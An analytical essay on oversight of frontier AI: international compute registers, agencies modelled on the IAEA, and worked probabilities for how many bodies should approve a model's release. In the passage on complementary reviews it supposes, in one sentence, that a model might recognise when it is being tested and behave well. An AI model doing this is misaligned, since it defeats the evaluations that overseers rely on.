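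A shared register tolerates some failures. Accurate records from two of the four local authorities are enough to confirm that the run is covered. If each authority has a 90 per cent chance of sending accurate records, and they fail independently, at least two will send them 99.6 per cent of the time. If confirmation depends on a lead authority that is just as reliable, the chance is at most 90 per cent. The shared register's advantage shrinks if the local authorities tend to fail together, for example because they all copy the developer's figures.

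The lead regulator would also have the usual reasons to be lenient with a developer based in its own country. It could still be the single point of contact that developers would understandably prefer, without being the only authority that sees the records.

Full centralisation is realistic within a country such as the United States, where federal inspectors already enter nuclear plants in every state. Between countries, a shared register requires governments to give up much less and still lets them add up the compute. Members would need to agree on joint stop orders beforehand, because four governments are unlikely to negotiate them during an 87-day run. The register's staff would also need the right to see each site's original records.

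This arrangement also has a reasonable claim to legitimacy, because people can challenge their own country's inspectors through their courts and legislature. They can't challenge inspectors abroad in this way, even though a model trained there could harm them, so each member would need a say in how the register is run.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In 2023 the Pope and several academics, companies and political leaders suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Belfield has worked out a version in some detail. His International AI Agency would set common safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Spreading the benefits would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join, much as the IAEA offers help with peaceful nuclear technology.

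The agency would grow in stages. Government institutes would first test models and share their results, and regular summits would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then monitor compliance, first by checking that companies had published what they promised and later by checking chips remotely. Inspections of the largest data centres would come last. Belfield expects this to be slow, since the IAEA did not have its model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened.

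In principle any country could join, but Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. He cites general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and fears of Chinese spying. The agency would have little power to punish anyone by itself, and Trager and colleagues consider reporting violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, too political and too slow for AI.

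The IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check only countries without nuclear weapons. The great powers share an interest in these inspections because the inspections stop other countries from getting the bomb. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers, so the IAEA's record with smaller countries is weak evidence of whether those powers would let inspectors in.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

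Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. Their proposed International AI Organization would decide whether each country's oversight was good enough, much as American federal nuclear regulators assess a US state's programme before handing over authority.

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with governments, companies and independent experts.
2. Each country writes them into law. It might license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips.
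3. The organisation checks the country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The International Civil Aviation Organization works in a similar way. It audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country does not meet the organisation's standards.

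Any country could join, and those that failed the audit would lose trade. In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt the trade bans to get its certificate. Countries normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but here a country that wanted to keep trading with the rule-breaker would have to change its own law and risk its certificate. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others might follow.

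The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see where a car was made but not whether an uncertified model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that governments would need new methods. A ban on selling chips to uncertified countries looks more practical.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years. They also report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 to 76 per cent between 2012 and 2022. This is better evidence that outside pressure can change national rules, though they admit that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

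The plan does not settle who would run the organisation, but it would give seats to leading AI countries, other countries, technical experts and civil society. The organisation could be part of the United Nations or a private non-profit body. A non-profit might act faster but would find it harder to win acceptance around the world. Two of the plan's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, one of the companies the organisation would regulate.

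### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield combines his agency with three other institutions. National regulators would oversee training runs in their own countries, and the agency would check them. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together.

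The agreement would enforce membership through access to chips. Belfield argues that countries cannot rely on stockpiles for long because each generation of chips is soon out of date. The agreement would need only a few active members, since the most important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that could lose access because they import many chips but lack strong AI rules. China would probably stay excluded at first, but he argues that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access if others could verify its assurances.

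For the joint project, Belfield suggests partners such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would share the cost of a very large computing cluster, probably in the United States. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contribute money and parts to an American-led project, though he notes the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

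He ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on legitimacy is doubtful because he expects the American government to make the main decisions and inform or consult its allies, who can withdraw if they disagree. That would give allied citizens only a weak voice and people in excluded countries none.

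The plan also combines promotion and oversight. In its later stages, manufacturers might sell the best chips first, or even exclusively, to the joint project. The governments controlling the chip supply would then own a stake in the main buyer. An excluded country could reasonably ask whether the reason was safety or commercial advantage. The agency would oversee the project, but many of the same governments would run both.

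Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024, when an American executive order required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so one of the national systems the plan builds on no longer exists in that form.

### Chips, secrets and great powers

Critics of the IAEA model say that nuclear inspectors deal with physical material, whereas AI is software. Belfield replies that training takes physical resources, and he expects the largest runs in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list.

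This is a good reply about finding training runs, but inspectors still learn less from counting chips than from measuring plutonium. Eight missing kilograms of plutonium are alarming whatever the owner intends, but 25,000 chips could have a harmless use, such as weather forecasting. Inspectors must therefore find out what the chips did, and the 1946 plan for international ownership was meant to avoid a problem close to this one. Training may also become harder to observe, and Belfield accepts that his plans would then be much less compelling.

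A register needs only chip numbers, dates and totals, which reveal little about how a model works, but judging whether a model is safe may require knowledge that a company and its government want to protect. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to act as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. They also describe how the IAEA persuaded governments to share intelligence after inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme, by limiting access to a few staff, having them sign confidentiality agreements and punishing leaks. Trager and colleagues expect similar measures to help with AI, but think leading countries will still withhold some information.

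The great powers may refuse all inspections. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to inspections blocked several arms control agreements. The agreements reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that did not require permission to enter a site. Similar monitoring is possible for AI, since infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But these images cannot show whether the machines inside are training a model or how large the model is.

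If one of the four jurisdictions refused to join the register, the other three would still report 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations, more than enough to show that the run was covered. If a great power hosted the whole run and refused to join, the register would receive no records, and other countries would have to trust that power's regulator. Runs hosted in a single country may be more common, because when Belfield was writing, developers usually trained each model in data centres close together.

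## How many bodies should have to approve a model's release?

Deciding whether a finished model is safe to release takes more judgement than adding up the compute used to train it, and reviewers will sometimes clear a dangerous model or block a safe one. Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake, or reduce one and increase the other, depending on how many of them must agree and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

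### Second chances and second hurdles

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a general version of this problem in the 1980s, in papers including *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). In what they call a polyarchy, any manager can approve a project alone, so if one manager rejects it, another may still approve it. In a hierarchy, each manager in turn must approve the project, so any of them can stop it. A committee accepts a project if a set number of its members approve.

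Suppose three bodies review every frontier model and decide independently. Each clears 10 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of three can approve | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 72.9% |

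If any one body can approve a model, a dangerous one is blocked only when all three reject it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of the time, so 27.1 per cent get through. If all three must approve, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent get through. Under the two-of-three rule, exactly two bodies can be wrong in three ways, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 per cent. Adding the 0.1 per cent chance that all three are wrong, 2.8 per cent of dangerous models get through.

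Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of mistake compared with a single reviewer, while the other two rules each reduce one kind and increase the other. Requiring the third approval stops another 2.7 per cent of dangerous models but blocks another 24.3 per cent of safe ones. If one submitted model in 20 is dangerous, safe models are 19 times as common, so the third approval is worth requiring only when releasing a dangerous model does more than 171 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

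For an accident that does $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the American state laws, requiring unanimity would be worthwhile only if blocking a safe model cost less than about $6 million, which is very little for a frontier model. For an engineered pandemic that did $1 trillion in damage, that limit would be nearly $6 billion, and requiring unanimity would look much more sensible.

This agrees with the general result described in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991). Majority rule is best when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and the gains from good projects balance the losses from bad ones. Unanimity is best when the projects are poor enough and the committee is small.

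The example assumes that reviewers behave the same way under every rule, which is doubtful. Sah points out that a reviewer whose approval is final has reason to be stricter, partly because it also sees projects that others have rejected. If developers went to another body only after a rejection, 32 per cent of the models reaching that body would be dangerous, rather than 5 per cent. A reviewer that didn't know about the rejection would have no reason to be more careful, so a system that allows such forum shopping should at least require the bodies to share their decisions.

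Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort, which earlier work on duplicated agencies had taken as given. An agency that expects two others to catch its mistakes may check less carefully. If each body carelessly cleared 30 per cent of dangerous models, the two-of-three rule would clear 21.6 per cent, more than twice as many as one careful reviewer would.

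### Three offices with one blind spot

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau opened a defence of duplication in government with the story of a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed the plane by using its other features to compensate. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this was why it was reliable. He warned that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

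The pilot in Landau's story had other ways to steer, not a spare rudder. Copies of the same part give less protection. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta. A 747 can fly on fewer than its four engines, but the ash stopped all four, and they restarted only after the plane had left the cloud.

Release reviewers could fail together in a similar way. Suppose that half the time the three bodies share one reading of the evidence, perhaps because they all use the developer's test results, and so reach the same decision. In those cases they clear 10 per cent of dangerous models, just as a single reviewer would. In the other half, the two-of-three rule clears 2.8 per cent, so the overall rate is 6.4 per cent.

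Unanimity is weakened far more, because the share of dangerous models it clears rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. If one submitted model in 20 is dangerous, about one in 14,000 of the models that three independent reviewers approve will be dangerous. With the shared reading, the figure is about one in 300, although the certificates would look the same.

Adding more bodies would hardly help. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper on equipment, explains that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a shared failure. In the example, the chance of a shared failure is 5 per cent, and five bodies deciding by majority would still let through 5.4 per cent of dangerous models. Keeping three bodies but halving how often they share a reading would lower the figure to 4.6 per cent, so a government with money for two more bodies might do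 better to spend it on a different kind of test.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two complementary methods. One team would test the models, and another would examine how the developer works. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability that the developer ignored, and an examination can show that the developer never ran a test it had promised. A model that recognised when it was being tested and behaved well might fool every team that relied on tests, but it could not so easily alter the developer's records.

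Another option is to divide reviewers by type of risk. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes private evaluation bodies for separate dangers. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. The specialists might well be more accurate, but they would not check one another.

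Suppose three such specialists each had to approve a model, with the same error rates as before, and the model was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon. The biology body would clear it 10 per cent of the time, and each of the others, seeing nothing wrong in its own field, would clear it 90 per cent of the time. The model would get through 8.1 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than with one reviewer. The three bodies would still block 27.1 per cent of safe models. To let the dangerous model through only 2.8 per cent of the time, as under the two-of-three rule, each specialist would have to cut both error rates to about 3 per cent. Frazier avoids much of this problem by leaving the power to block a release with federal agencies.

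### Delay, and releases that nobody can recall

Every extra approval takes time. Sah notes that coordination almost always causes delay, which probably does more harm when conditions change quickly. Three 30-day reviews in sequence would take 90 days. If the bodies worked at the same time and each had an 80 per cent chance of finishing within 30 days, all three would finish on time in 51 per cent of cases. At least two would finish on time in 90 per cent of cases, and if two matching decisions were enough, there would be no need to wait for the third body when those two agreed.

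The two-of-three rule takes less work if the third reviewer is called in only when the first two disagree. The error rates stay the same, and the third reviewer has to assess only 18 per cent of models.

Delay is a poor reason to skip a review if nobody can undo the release. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) on control of frontier AI, argues that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it. Their example is a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

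The case for requiring unanimity is stronger for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model as a service, because a service can be withdrawn. If withdrawal would avoid nine-tenths of the harm, unanimity becomes worthwhile only when the harm without withdrawal is more than 1,710 times the loss from blocking a safe model, rather than 171 times. Two approvals might then be enough for a service even when published weights need all three. The distinction isn't perfect, because a service can do lasting damage before anyone notices, and thieves can steal weights that a developer meant to keep private.

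There is a case for letting one body order a short halt to a model already in service, as with a training run. If any one of the three bodies could suspend a model, together they would suspend 99.9 per cent of dangerous models but also 27.1 per cent of safe ones, so the suspensions would have to be short. Under ARI's plan, a senior federal official could order an immediate halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

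### The June 2026 export controls

The United States has already made a fast central decision of this kind, without those limits. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook wrote that the government had blocked foreign nationals from using them, and that Anthropic had temporarily disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its new model, Sol. The restrictions on both companies ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

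The government had a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had cyber abilities that alarmed officials and business leaders. In April, the company itself had decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). No law had set up a body to approve releases, but export controls were available immediately. They also worked after the release because Anthropic ran the models as a service, whereas the same order would have achieved little if the weights had been published.

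Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. ARI, which wants more regulation, also complained that the administration was preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, developers cannot know what would satisfy officials, and outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was real. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call such interventions "presidential regulation". They consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary rules (cited in Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

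The objection to the procedure holds even if officials were right about the models. Negotiation gave the companies a kind of private appeal, but a smaller developer might not have got a meeting. Congress could let officials act just as quickly while requiring them to publish criteria in advance and defend their orders in court. The episode provides little evidence about whether one body makes better decisions than several, because outsiders cannot tell whether this decision was good.

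### What the ruling on commissioners changes

Any federal body that approved releases would now be under closer presidential control than older American regulators were designed to be. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the law requiring the president to have cause to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The six-to-three decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

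President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, because otherwise the president cannot answer to the people. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and said it turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

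Like Conti-Brown's criticism of the Reserve Banks, this is an argument about input legitimacy. But a president may want a model released for reasons unrelated to its safety, such as competition with China or friendship with its developer, and a reviewer he can dismiss will find it harder to refuse.

The court treated the Federal Reserve differently, ruling five to four in a separate decision that Lisa Cook could keep her seat on the Board while her case continues and that the president could not dismiss her without a hearing and evidence. Roberts relied on a national tradition of protecting central banks from political interference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026). A new AI regulator would have no such tradition to rely on.

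Congress can still require a commission to publish its reasons and let courts review its decisions, but it probably can't make several federal bodies independent of the same president. If three commissions each had to approve a model, a president who wanted it released could replace the members who refused. The three approvals would then amount to one decision in the disputes where separate judgements mattered most. A president can't dismiss state regulators, private bodies or foreign governments, which is one reason some current proposals include overseers outside the federal government.

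### Four proposals for a release regulator

The table compares four American proposals from 2026. The entries for the self-regulatory body follow one detailed version of that proposal, and the last row describes how a federal agency usually works.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who can overrule | Claim to legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-regulatory body | A private board with a majority of independent members | Industry, through a charge on computing providers | A federal agency, then the courts | Technical expertise under public supervision |
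| AI commission | Five commissioners, if Congress gives them licensing power | Undecided, perhaps AI companies | The courts, and the president through dismissals | Several viewpoints and public law |
| Standards board and auditors | The board sets the standard, auditors check, and developers release | For the board, a foundation, as in accounting | Public regulators, but only over appointments, as in accounting | Independence from both industry and the White House |
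| General technology agency | The agency, under laws that Congress passes | Normally taxpayers | Congress, the courts, and the president through dismissals | A law from elected legislators and a broad public purpose |

The self-regulatory body has had the most powerful supporters. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google's plan would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release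 in the United States.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version, which as of July would have reported to the SEC. By September, Gadinis described the Treasury's plan as a body reporting to a Treasury official.

The most detailed design comes from Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who had proposed such a body in April. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a board on which independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the federal supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove its members, so a president who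 wanted a different decision could not fire them. The supervisor would have to approve every rule, and could write its own if the board failed to act.

Thomas would take the money from companies that sell computing power, not directly from developers, so that no single developer could threaten the budget. This is better than letting developers pay their own reviewers. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares such reviewers to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. According to the article, governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would also probably not accept standards from an American body that industry funds.

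The law limits how independent the private board could be. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion could end the firm's business. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions, so judges would probably expect a federal agency to review that too. In Frazier's view, a lightly supervised private body uses public power without enough accountability, but heavy supervision makes it as slow as the agency it was meant to replace.

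The history of FINRA supports him. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted stock exchanges to take the lead in regulation while the government held its power in reserve. By 1975, the exchanges' failures had persuaded Congress to give the SEC much more control. If the same happened in AI, officials whom the president can dismiss would make the final decision to block a model. Thomas's board would still write the rules and collect the evidence, which might make an unreasonable order harder to defend in court, but it would not have an independent veto.

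The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would start with a public commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he prefers five members to a single head because they would deliberate more and bring in more perspectives. The commission could make rules, investigate and fine companies, and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. He thinks it should be independent but doubts that Congress can now make it so. The president might instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause, but nobody could enforce that promise.

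Five commissioners would normally read the same report from the same staff, so on a technical question they would be much closer to one reviewer than to five. They would be more useful for weighing the risks and benefits once they had the evidence, because different backgrounds help with that, as long as the president does not appoint five people who agree with him.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would keep the White House out of the decision. He points to international accounting standards, which began in 1973 with a committee set up by the accounting profession. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, a board independent of the industry replaced the committee, with full-time members paid by a foundation. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Gadinis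 wants a similar board to set AI safety standards, and auditors to check that each developer has followed them.

That record is strong evidence that a private standard can win acceptance across borders, and the other three proposals have no such evidence. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a company can correct its accounts a year later but can't recall published weights. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, and after the Enron scandal Congress had to create a new body to supervise those auditors.

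Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want a new expert agency for technology as a whole, which would test for safety, protect personal data and promote competition. They argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and a public agency, and AI has neither. A broad agency could also address an objection in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the public won't trust a body that tests for the dangers companies and security officials fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

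Creating a new agency would probably be slow. Thomas thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. It would also struggle to hire, since he estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. A president could still dismiss its head, and a company that disliked its work on competition might also lobby against its safety budget.

All four proposals allow a second opinion, but none makes it central. ARI's plan comes closer to doing so. For each type of risk, a government team and an accredited private examiner would both check whether a developer was following its safety framework, and a review would follow if their findings differed markedly. This is nearly the arrangement in which a third reviewer settles disagreements. Developers would pay the private examiners through a fund that the regulator controls, and no examiner could earn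 more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

The government would still make every binding decision, so the private examiner could not stop a release. But if the examiner found a danger that the government team had missed, officials would have to explain why they disagreed. Under ARI's plan, this double check would begin only once there are enough qualified private examiners, and the group says it is unclear whether there ever will be. Until then, only the government would examine developers.
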